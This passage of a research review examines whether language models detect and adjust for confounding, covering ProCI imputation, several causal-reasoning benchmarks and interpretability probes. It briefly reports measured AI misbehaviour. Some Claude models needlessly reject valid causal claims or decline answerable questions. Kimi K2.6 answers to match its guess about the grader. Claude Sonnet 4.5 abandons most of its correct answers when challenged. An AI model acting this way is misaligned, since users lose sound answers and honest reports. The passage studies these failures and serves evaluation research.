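5. A statistical test checks whether treatment is independent of the two outcomes, one real and one guessed, among people with the same measured and imputed values. If it isn't, the process returns to step 1 for another confounder.
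6. Once the test passes, a standard method estimates the effect.

The paper tested ProCI with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 on two well-known datasets, one about job training and one about twins. The error in the average effect fell in 29 of 40 comparisons and rose in 11, although the paper reports that ProCI consistently improved on five standard methods. In the best case on new job-training data, the error fell from 14.9 percentage points to 4.0, and in the worst it rose from 14.7 to 32.2.

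The main objection is that the imputed values can't contain information about the actual people beyond what somebody measured. Suppose nobody had recorded severity for the 1,000 patients. The data would then consist of four groups, and a model would have to guess the number of severe cases in each. The table shows two possible sets of guesses.

| Group | Patients | Severe, if doctors mostly treated severe cases | Severe, if doctors ignored severity |
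|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, recovered | 290 | 69% | 40% |
| Treated, did not recover | 210 | 95% | 64% |
| Untreated, recovered | 360 | 11% | 40% |
| Untreated, did not recover | 140 | 43% | 76% |
| Effect after adjustment | | +10 points | −14 points |

Both columns fit the records perfectly, so the data can't be used to choose between them. Adjusting for the guesses in the first column, which happen to be true, gives the right answer, while adjusting for those in the second makes the treatment look harmful. The conclusion therefore depends on what the model assumes about doctors. That assumption may be a good one, since language models are trained on a lot of medical text, but the method presents it as if it were data.

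Bad guesses can also create bias where there was none. In an example from the paper, the model infers that patients had high incomes if they had surgery and recovered well, and low incomes if they missed surgery or did badly. Imputed income is then a collider, because it is an effect of both treatment and outcome. Suppose a coin flip decides who has surgery, surgery has no effect on recovery, and half of all patients recover. The unadjusted comparison correctly shows a 50% recovery rate in both groups. But if the model assigns a high income to 90% of those who had surgery and recovered, and to 10% of everyone else, adjusting for income puts the recovery rate at 34% with surgery and 50% without.

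The test in step 5 offers little protection because it relies on outcomes that the same model guessed. Passing shows that the model's guesses are consistent with each other. The paper justifies the test by assuming that the model's knowledge covers all the relevant hidden confounders, which is the point in dispute. It also reports that imputed confounders are more closely related to treatment and outcome than random ones, but this is inevitable when the model is given each person's treatment and outcome before it chooses the values.

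The 29 improvements still need an explanation. The models' background knowledge may have helped, as in the first column of the table. The models may also have known something about the datasets, since the job-training data come from a famous 1986 study.

A follow-up suggests how easily the procedure can go wrong. In *VIGOR+*, Zhu and Liu (2025) ran one round of ProCI on the twins data, where the treatment is being the heavier twin and the outcome is death within a year. The language model proposed the efficiency of the placenta, a medically sensible choice, but the imputed values barely improved a statistical model of the data. They then gave the language model feedback on the fit and asked for new suggestions. The third, the quality of prenatal care, met the target and brought the estimated effect close to a published benchmark. But prenatal care can't be a confounder here, as placental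 efficiency could be, because twins share their mother's prenatal care and it therefore can't affect which of them is heavier.

Imputation also needs realistic numbers. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) found that models were poor at describing how traits such as diabetes and income are distributed in the US population. An analyst who wants to use a model's background knowledge can instead state its assumptions as ranges, for example that between 50% and 90% of treated patients were severe cases, and report how the effect changes across them.

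## Noticing confounding in data analysis and advice

In the Coronary Drug Project experiment, the researchers asked models directly which variables were confounders. Someone who gives a language model a spreadsheet or a business plan usually asks only whether something works or what to do next, so the model has to identify possible confounding without being prompted. Models that can name a confounder when asked often don't mention one otherwise, although part of this gap in published results comes from how researchers worded the questions.

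### Data analysis with fewer hints

*Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests ten models on causal questions about 75 simulated datasets, each with more than 500 rows. The questions cover six kinds of pitfall: confounding, interventions, counterfactuals, mediation, the direction of causation, and whether a result carries over to other populations. Each question comes in five versions with progressively fewer hints. For Simpson's paradox (the reversal seen in the 1,000 patients), the easiest version names the confounder, tells the model to adjust for it and asks whether the paradox is present. The hardest version asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome.

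The models answered either directly from the raw rows or by writing code and interpreting its output. GPT-4o graded the responses against a rubric, so the scores are percentages of the available points. The last two columns cover all six kinds of pitfall.

| Model | Confounding, direct | Confounding, with code | All pitfalls with code, most hints | All pitfalls with code, fewest hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
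| o4-mini | 41.4% | 62.0% | 56.7% | 32.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.3% | 47.1% | 57.8% | 19.7% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 25.9% | 38.6% | 55.6% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.1% | 37.2% | 46.0% | 21.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.7% | 32.9% | 39.7% | 18.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 17.3% | 4.7% | 9.4% | 2.7% |

GPT-4.1 scored nearly three times as high on confounding when it used code. Some of the low scores without code probably reflect counting errors rather than poor causal judgement, because tallying hundreds of rows unaided is hard. Mistral 7B did worse with code because its programs often failed to run.

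The easiest questions mostly test whether a model can follow instructions, so the last column is the best measure of noticing, though it may be too harsh. Full marks on Simpson's paradox require the model to explain that the overall figures are misleading. A response that adjusted for age without comment and reported the right effect could lose points for omitting an explanation that only the easier questions ask for. The grading was also imprecise. When three doctoral students in statistics regraded 150 responses, their scores differed from GPT-4o's by an average of 11% of the available points.

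The confounding score combines Simpson's paradox with Berkson's paradox, a form of collider bias, and the two need opposite treatment. In the published example of Simpson's paradox, the columns are age group, drug and recovery, and the right analysis adjusts for age group. In the Berkson's paradox example, the columns are disease A, disease B and hospitalization. Both diseases put people in hospital, so adjusting for hospitalization creates an association between them. A model that always adjusted for the third variable would get only the first example right. Du and colleagues don't publish separate scores for the two problems, so readers can't check whether models do this.

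An analyst can't distinguish a confounder from a collider using the numbers alone, and has to rely on what the column names mean. Names can also mislead, as Du and colleagues showed with invented data about a drink that either improved or damaged health. They called the drink "HealthPlus" in some versions and "UltraSugar" in others, without changing the data. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash concluded that HealthPlus was good for people and UltraSugar bad for them, whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial in all four versions. Each model was therefore right in two of the four versions, no better than expected from guessing. An analyst can reasonably use names to decide which way a causal arrow runs, but GPT-4o and Gemini seem to have used them to decide whether the drink was healthy.

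Models can also report confounding where there is none. Du and colleagues gave several models the success rates of men and women applying for Dutch research grants and asked whether the data revealed bias against women. Every model either attributed the difference to gender bias or mentioned Simpson's paradox. According to the researchers' analysis, women had not applied disproportionately to the more competitive disciplines, so the paradox didn't apply, and the differences within disciplines were small enough to be chance.

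### Agents that run the whole analysis

All ten of those models are old. Newer ones can work as agents that open the files, write the code, check the output and try again. Chou et al. (2026), in *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ten simulated datasets from a 2016 competition. The model recovered the true effect in nine of them when it used their software tools, but did far worse with only a prompt. Chou et al. fixed the analysis plan beforehand, so the result shows that the model can carry out an analysis but doesn't show whether it can choose what to adjust for.

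Few real datasets have a known causal effect. One exception is a job-training experiment that Chou et al. also used. Researchers can replace its randomized control group with people from national surveys, then compare an analysis's estimate with the experimental result. No published test on real data seems to report how often agents adjust for a mediator or a collider, though the benchmark by Sawarni and colleagues penalises both mistakes.

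The best recent evidence comes from simulated data. Leban and colleagues usually gave their twelve agents a data table with each story and had them estimate effects with code. On the harder of the two exams, when the graph had a simple measured confounder, the agents passed an average of 95% of the tasks graded right or wrong. In ten other tasks, the agents had to identify adjustment sets or the variables that an analyst must not adjust for, and every agent's median answer was exactly right.

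Even so, the agents' estimates were often wrong. Leban and colleagues read the records of 941 failed attempts to estimate an effect and found that the agent's first stated plan suited the causal graph in 94% of them, so the mistakes usually came later. The harder exam replaces some variables with several noisy measurements, and median errors were five to fifteen times as large with the worst measurements as with the best. Labrecque's warning about badly measured confounders applies here, because an agent can adjust for the right variable and still leave much of the confounding in place.

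These agents had an advantage over most analysts because the stories included every causal link, even those from unmeasured variables. The agents therefore had to recognise confounders from their descriptions, but never had to think of any themselves.

### Advice about adopting AI

A manager asking for advice may not mention causes. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) compared how four models responded to academic questions and to requests for business advice on the same topics. All six scenarios were about companies that adopted AI, and each involved a correlation too weak to support a causal claim. Each model responded to both versions of every scenario ten times, for a total of 480 responses.

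In one scenario, consultants at a firm took 40% less time to write reports after the firm introduced generative AI. The firm may have improved its workflow at the same time, which would also speed up report writing. In the academic version, the model must examine the data from a causal perspective and say whether they show that AI improves efficiency. In the advisory version, a company that has heard about the 40% reduction is considering AI and asks the model how to judge the matter.

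Claude Opus 4.7 scored every response from 0 to 3:

- 0 for treating the correlation as causal
- 1 for a vague reservation, such as advice to consider the matter carefully
- 2 for naming a specific alternative explanation, such as a confounder or reverse causation
- 3 for explaining what evidence is missing, such as a control group

Okumura counted a score of 2 or more as cautious. Opus 4.7 was also one of the models under test, so Okumura scored 50 of its advisory responses without seeing the automatic scores. Okumura's scores agreed with the automatic scores on 90% of these responses.

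| Model | Academic question | Request for advice | Consulting-firm advice only | Advice, after a request to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 of 60 | 10 of 60 | 10 of 10 | 56 of 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 60 of 60 | 11 of 60 | 10 of 10 | 59 of 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60 of 60 | 10 of 60 | 10 of 10 | 60 of 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 of 60 | 4 of 60 | 4 of 10 | 44 of 60 |

The models responded cautiously to 91.7–100% of academic questions but only 6.7–18.3% of requests for advice. In a separate run, Okumura followed each piece of advice with this prompt: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." Depending on the model, 71.4–100% of the incautious responses then became cautious. Okumura concludes that the models can be cautious but that a tendency to be helpful suppresses this ability when someone wants advice.

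The comparison is seriously flawed because five of the six advisory prompts leave out the statistics. Okumura's main text describes the statistical content of the two versions as identical, but the full prompts in the appendix show the omission. One says only that a company would like to adopt AI agents to become more efficient and asks where to start. Okumura explains the omission by calling the statistics a shared background to both versions, but every attempt took place in a new session, so models given these five prompts never saw the statistics. A model that responded to one of them with sensible first steps therefore hadn't misread a correlation.

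The consulting-firm scenario is the only one that gives the figures in both versions. The models were cautious in 34 of 40 advisory responses to that scenario, compared with 1 of 200 across the other five. Okumura attributes the difference to wording, since the consulting-firm prompt asks how to judge the matter while the others ask for a plan or a persuasive argument. That may be right, but it is also the only advisory prompt that includes the figures, so the effects of the wording and the figures are confounded. Including the figures in all six advisory prompts would separate the two explanations.

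The study shows that these models rarely question a plan's causal assumptions when someone asks for help carrying it out. A good consultant might have asked why the company expected AI agents to make it more efficient.

The follow-up request is better evidence that the models have an ability they don't use. Of the 207 responses that lacked caution, 186 became cautious, although the request didn't mention confounders or reverse causation. The models can evidently supply such explanations once someone raises the subject of causes. That is a more limited ability than judging whether a causal claim is justified, which the study can't test because none of its scenarios justified one. Suppose the consulting firm had assigned the AI tools to consultants at random, and those who got them had become 40% faster than the rest. The figure would then be good evidence of an effect, and an objection about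 improved workflows would be mistaken. A model that raised this objection whenever the word "causal" appeared would still have counted as cautious under Okumura's scoring.

### Tests that penalise needless refusal

A test can tell judgement from habitual hedging only if it also includes claims that a model should accept. Geng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *CausalT5k*, collected 5,147 short cases for this purpose. Some describe a sound design, such as a randomized trial or a lottery for places, and the model should accept the causal claim. Others contain one of ten traps, including confounding, Simpson's paradox and reverse causation, and the model should reject it. These are the results on a balanced sample of 100 cases:

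| Model | Valid claims accepted | Invalid claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 40% | 96% |

The two Claude models rejected many valid claims. The five models would have looked almost the same if the sample had contained only invalid claims, as Okumura's scenarios did.

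Some of the disagreement is about what "cause" means. In one valid case, someone struck a match, friction created heat and the match lit. Claude Haiku 3.5 rejected the claim that striking the match caused it to light as an oversimplification, because oxygen was also necessary. Geng and colleagues count that as a needless refusal, and most people would agree. Another case claims that printing money to cover deficits caused Germany's hyperinflation in the 1920s. Geng and colleagues label the claim invalid, partly because it singles out one cause, but all six models they tested accepted it, as many economists would. History accounts for 33 of the 42 cases that at least four models got wrong, so questionable labels may explain some of those failures.

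CausalT5k also gives reasons to be careful with Okumura's results. In a set of 1,000 cases, five older models named the flaw in 77–91% of them, but in about half of all cases they named it and still didn't reject the claim. For example, GPT-4o acknowledged that national wealth explains why countries that eat more chocolate win more Nobel prizes, then concluded that the evidence weakly supported a positive relationship. Okumura's scale would probably count that response as cautious, since it names a confounder. (The size of this gap is uncertain. On a different set of 1,360 cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted only 1.5% of the tempting but invalid claims, which is hard to reconcile with the 55% of cases in which it supposedly named a flaw without acting on it.)

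A response to an invalid claim in CausalT5k gets full marks only if it identifies the problem, requests the information that would settle the matter, and declines to endorse the claim until that information is available. In one case, golfers who use a particular brand of ball score better but are also more experienced. The response should include the question of whether golfers of equal skill used different balls; "More research is needed" isn't enough.

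Geng and colleagues challenged models' answers to 304 questions and recorded how often the models changed them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 75% of its right answers, and its accuracy fell from 97% to 27%. GPT-5.2 abandoned 13%, and its accuracy hardly changed. Okumura's request to reconsider was much more neutral than a challenge, but a model may still treat any such request as a sign that its first answer was wrong. Repeating the request after sound advice, such as advice based on a randomized trial, would show whether the models can maintain a justified claim.

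The exams by Leban and colleagues also penalise both kinds of mistake and cover newer models. In 56 of the 200 tasks on the harder exam, the graph and the observed data can't determine the answer, so the agent should decline to give one. The table converts the published rates into approximate numbers of mistakes per run.

| Agent | Answered when it should have declined (of 56) | Declined when it could have answered (of 144) |
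|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 31 | 14 |

Most of the unjustified answers involved instrumental variables. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and unmeasured soil permeability affects both irrigation and erosion. The subsidy is an instrument, but it doesn't by itself determine the average effect of irrigation on erosion. Most agents answered as if it did. Claude Opus 4.8 assumed linear relationships, which the story doesn't specify. Kimi K2.6, an open model, worked out that the instrument wasn't enough but gave the wrong answer because it guessed that the grader would expect it.

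CausalT5k, by contrast, lists instrumental variables among the sound designs. The two tests are consistent, because a valid instrument can show that a treatment has some effect without showing how large the average effect is. The correct answer therefore depends on whether the question is about the existence of an effect or its average size.

The needless refusals were mainly on front-door graphs, like the one with smoking, tar and cancer, where a measured mediator makes it possible to estimate the effect despite an unmeasured common cause. An agent that declined whenever it saw an unmeasured common cause would correctly decline the irrigation question but would also decline the smoking question, which can be answered. GPT-6 Astra almost never declined needlessly or answered when it should have declined, so its caution can't be just a habit, at least when the story includes all the causal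 links and the instructions explain how to decline.

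## Whether correct adjustment amounts to causal understanding

GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect record on those stories would not convince everyone that it understands causes. Some researchers argue that language models only repeat causal statements from their training text, and others argue that a system trained on text can't learn about interventions at all. Neither argument is specifically about the backdoor criterion, and both are weaker when applied to it.

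### The causal parrots argument

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argue that language models can talk about causes without being causal. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Text states causal facts. An encyclopedia will mention, for example, that temperature falls with altitude.
2. Training teaches a model which statements go with which questions.
3. A model can therefore say correctly that altitude affects temperature without having any measurements or any model of the atmosphere.
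4. Whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, this is the reason.

Hardly anyone disputes the first three steps. The conclusion depends on the fourth, which Zečević and colleagues offer as a conjecture. Proving it would require tracing the causal facts in the training data and showing that repeating them is optimal under the training objective. They consider this infeasible or at least extremely difficult.

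One of their own results counts against the conjecture. GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions about chains of causes with made-up names such as "Quab" and "Blaong", whose effects are not described in any encyclopedia. Applying a general pattern to new material is a large part of what people mean by reasoning, so the result matters even if, as a defender could reply, the model was repeating a pattern it had learned (if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C).

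Textbooks state the backdoor criterion, so a model can recite it, but they can't list the answer for every graph. There are about 4 × 10¹⁸ possible causal graphs on ten named variables, and more than a trillion even if graphs that differ only in their variable names are counted as one. A model that reliably finds valid adjustment sets in random graphs must be working out its answers, though it may be using a shortcut that happens to suit the test.

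The argument is stronger when the model has to supply the graph. *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* reports that methods based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beat earlier ones at producing correct causal arguments. Zečević and colleagues object that models answer one standard test, made up of 108 pairs of variables such as altitude and temperature, from the variables' names alone.

Recalling facts is still useful to an analyst who needs a graph. Epidemiologists also learn from books that smoking damages the lungs. The difficulties are that text contains false claims and that some necessary facts, such as how the doctors at one hospital decided whom to treat, may not be in any text.

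### Whether text is observational data

The other argument is that language models can't learn about interventions because they learn by predicting text that they passively receive, and a theorem shows that observations alone almost never determine the effects of interventions. In 2018 Pearl held that machine learning had not got past the lowest rung of the ladder of causation, and Zečević and colleagues quote a later remark in which he called large models "castles in the air".

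Pearl has since given up part of this argument. He told the science writer Dana Mackenzie that ChatGPT had made him reconsider, because "text may contain information on levels two and three" (Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*). The mistake was to treat text like the records of the 1,000 patients. A report of a randomized trial describes an intervention and its result, and as Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, the data are still experimental for someone who only reads the report. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *At 87 Pearl is still able to change his mind*, adds that text records people's decisions and how they turned out.

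Pearl still maintained that ChatGPT had no causal model. With enough prompting, it had correctly explained that a prisoner facing two riflemen would die even if one of them held fire. Pearl predicted that it would need the same help again with a problem that had the same structure but a different subject, such as inoculations. His prediction was reasonable for the ChatGPT of 2023, but it doesn't fit the newest models well. GPT-6 Astra kept its accuracy across Leban and colleagues' stories, which covered many subjects.

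Applying the backdoor criterion to a given graph requires only deduction from its arrows, not knowledge of interventions. The dagitty software does this without any data, so the theorem can't show that language models are unable to do it. But dagitty also does it without understanding what a drug does, so a model's success doesn't by itself show that the model understands causation.

### Learning to experiment by imitation

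Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether a system can learn a causal strategy without acting during training. They trained a small agent to imitate an expert working with causal graphs of five variables, A to E. In each episode, the expert changed every variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to maximize a chosen variable. In the training examples, D never affected E, even indirectly, although the two could be correlated through a common cause.

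The researchers then gave the agent graphs in which D was the strongest influence on E. The agent experimented, discovered the new link and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices were closer to the expert's than to those of any of four simpler strategies, two of which used only correlations.

Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, did something similar in a text game where the player has to experiment to find out whether colour, shape or texture matters. After four worked examples in which only two of these features ever mattered, it could handle episodes in which the third mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

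These experiments refute the claim that passive training can teach only correlations. They are weaker evidence about adjustment, because both systems could intervene when tested. Intervening on a variable removes the arrows into it, so neither system had to choose an adjustment set. An analyst uses the backdoor criterion when no experiment is available.

### Attempts to separate recall from reasoning

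Chi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, distinguish two levels of causal reasoning. Level-1 reasoning retrieves causal knowledge from a model's parameters or from the prompt, while level-2 reasoning can also work out causal knowledge that is new to the model. They believe language models only reach level 1. One reason they give is that models produce words in sequence, and word order often differs from the order of cause and effect. This is true, but people also write one word at a time and can still describe causes correctly.

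Their main evidence is a set of questions based on news articles from 2024, which the models could not have seen in training. Claude 3 Opus scored 99.1% on COPA, a much older set of everyday questions about causes, but 75.8% on the easier version of the new test and 69.2% on the harder one.

Chi and colleagues blame the unfamiliar material, but novelty is confounded with difficulty. The harder version, for instance, includes false cause-effect pairs meant to mislead the model. Scores on the older tests also don't fall steadily as the material gets newer. Claude 3 Opus, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 all did better on CausalNet than on e-CARE, although e-CARE's material is older. ChatGPT wrote CausalNet, and Chi and colleagues suspect that CausalNet resembles ChatGPT's training data. Their own questions also involve only one cause and one effect, so there is no confounder to adjust for.

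Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, study a mistake closer to confounding. They call it "rung collapse", which means answering a question about an intervention with an association. Rejecting the treatment for the 1,000 patients because 58% is less than 72% would be an example. They worry that a model can get right answers this way and that training will then reinforce the habit. They prove that rewarding right answers can't favor causal reasoning over associational reasoning when both give the same answer. But training questions can include cases like the 1,000 patients, where the answers differ and relying on the raw comparison gets no reward.

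The measured rate of rung collapse on CausalT5K's 1,360 tempting but invalid claims was 17.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 3.7% for GPT-5.2. These are error rates, so they include every wrong answer, whatever its cause, and leave out right answers that came from bad reasoning, which were the original worry.

In a follow-up experiment by Chang and Geng, GPT-5.2 corrected 24.5% of its mistakes when asked "Are you sure?" and 77.6% when told that it was wrong and given a critique of its causal reasoning. The causal content may not explain the improvement, because in a larger test a critique of the same length without causal vocabulary worked about as well for GPT-5.2 (74.5%, against 69.9% for the causal one). For GPT-4 Turbo, the causal critique worked slightly better (58.7% against 52.8%).

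### Three standards

Part of this disagreement is about what should count as understanding. At least three standards are possible, and each requires different evidence.

The easiest standard of causal understanding to meet is giving the right answer. The evidence for meeting it is accuracy on questions graded to accept every valid adjustment set. Meeting this standard is enough for many practical purposes if the test resembles the questions people will ask.

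A stricter standard is that the model's procedure still works when the wording, names or graph change. A test of this should include some changes that affect the correct answer and some that don't. If "severity" is renamed "Quab" in the example of the 1,000 patients, the model should still adjust for it. If the arrow between Quab and the treatment is then reversed, the model should stop adjusting for it. A model that always adjusts would fail the second test. The small drop that Clarke and colleagues saw without the graph suggests that models may similarly be adjusting without relying on the graph.

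Training can produce the right answers without such a procedure. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (Jin, 2024) describes a test in which models had to infer causes from lists of correlations. Seventeen models performed close to chance. Further training helped on familiar kinds of question, but the models failed again on unfamiliar ones.

*Caliper* tests the effect of names by replacing the variables in CLadder questions with placeholders such as X1 and X2. These are the average scores of five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, which had to answer immediately:

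| Type of question | Ordinary names | Placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor adjustment | 53.1% | 48.3% |
| Collider bias | 58.5% | 50.8% |
| Average treatment effect | 72.0% | 61.3% |
| All questions about interventions | 61.8% | 54.2% |
| All questions about associations | 50.8% | 51.2% |

On questions about interventions, the models lost most of their advantage over guessing. Substituting the placeholders for CLadder's invented words made almost no difference, so their clumsiness doesn't seem to explain the drop. Scores on questions about associations did not change, which *Caliper* also treats as evidence that the new questions are not harder in general, but those scores started at chance and had little room to fall. The backdoor result is uninformative for the same reason. Nine larger models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, also answered without writing out any steps and lost an average of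 6.7 points on questions about interventions. A current model in reasoning mode might do much better.

The third standard is that the model uses the rule without being asked. The evidence has to come from ordinary requests that contain the relevant figures but don't mention confounding, and some of them should involve sound causal claims. Most of Okumura's advice prompts aren't requests of this kind, and none involves a sound causal claim. This standard measures habit as well as understanding, since a student can know a rule and not think to use it.

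People don't always meet these standards either. The statistician Paul Rosenbaum gave advice that fails for the M-graph, and Lampinen and colleagues cite continuing disputes about confounding in medicine as a sign that the problem is hard even for scientists. These examples show that someone can understand causes and still occasionally make a mistake with a collider, but they don't give an error rate to compare with a model's.

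### Looking inside the models

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) used a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, on 80 CLadder questions that contradict common sense, such as one set in a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. The probe recovered the right answer at least 96.9% of the time for every model, while the models' own answers were right 35.0–52.5% of the time. Ding and Zhang conclude that a model can represent the right answer internally and still output the wrong one.

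The probe may be picking up something simpler than causal reasoning. It worked almost as well on a model with 0.5 billion parameters as on one with 72 billion. Ding and Zhang checked for misleading wording, but comparing two numbers is enough to answer many CLadder questions.

A probe also can't show that the model uses the information. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticises researchers for describing associations inside models as if they were causal effects. Researchers have to change an internal state to find out whether it affects the answer. When Ding and Zhang shifted Qwen2.5-7B's activity along the direction they had identified, its answers barely changed. Copying the entire state from a matching commonsense question corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers, but they copied it from near the end of the network, so they may have just transferred the other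 question's answer.

In *Vernier*, Yu (2026) investigated why models score lower when placeholders replace ordinary names. Training on both versions of each question closed the gap in several Qwen and Llama models, and copying internal states from one version to the other could transfer the answer. Yu concludes that the models still had the necessary information after the renaming but weren't using it properly. But the training questions came from CLadder, so the models could also have learned its shortcuts. Yu acknowledges that closing the gap doesn't prove deeper causal understanding.

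A brief search found no study of this kind on the backdoor criterion itself. Researchers could look for internal activity that tracks whether a path is open or blocked, change that activity, and see whether the model chooses a different adjustment set.
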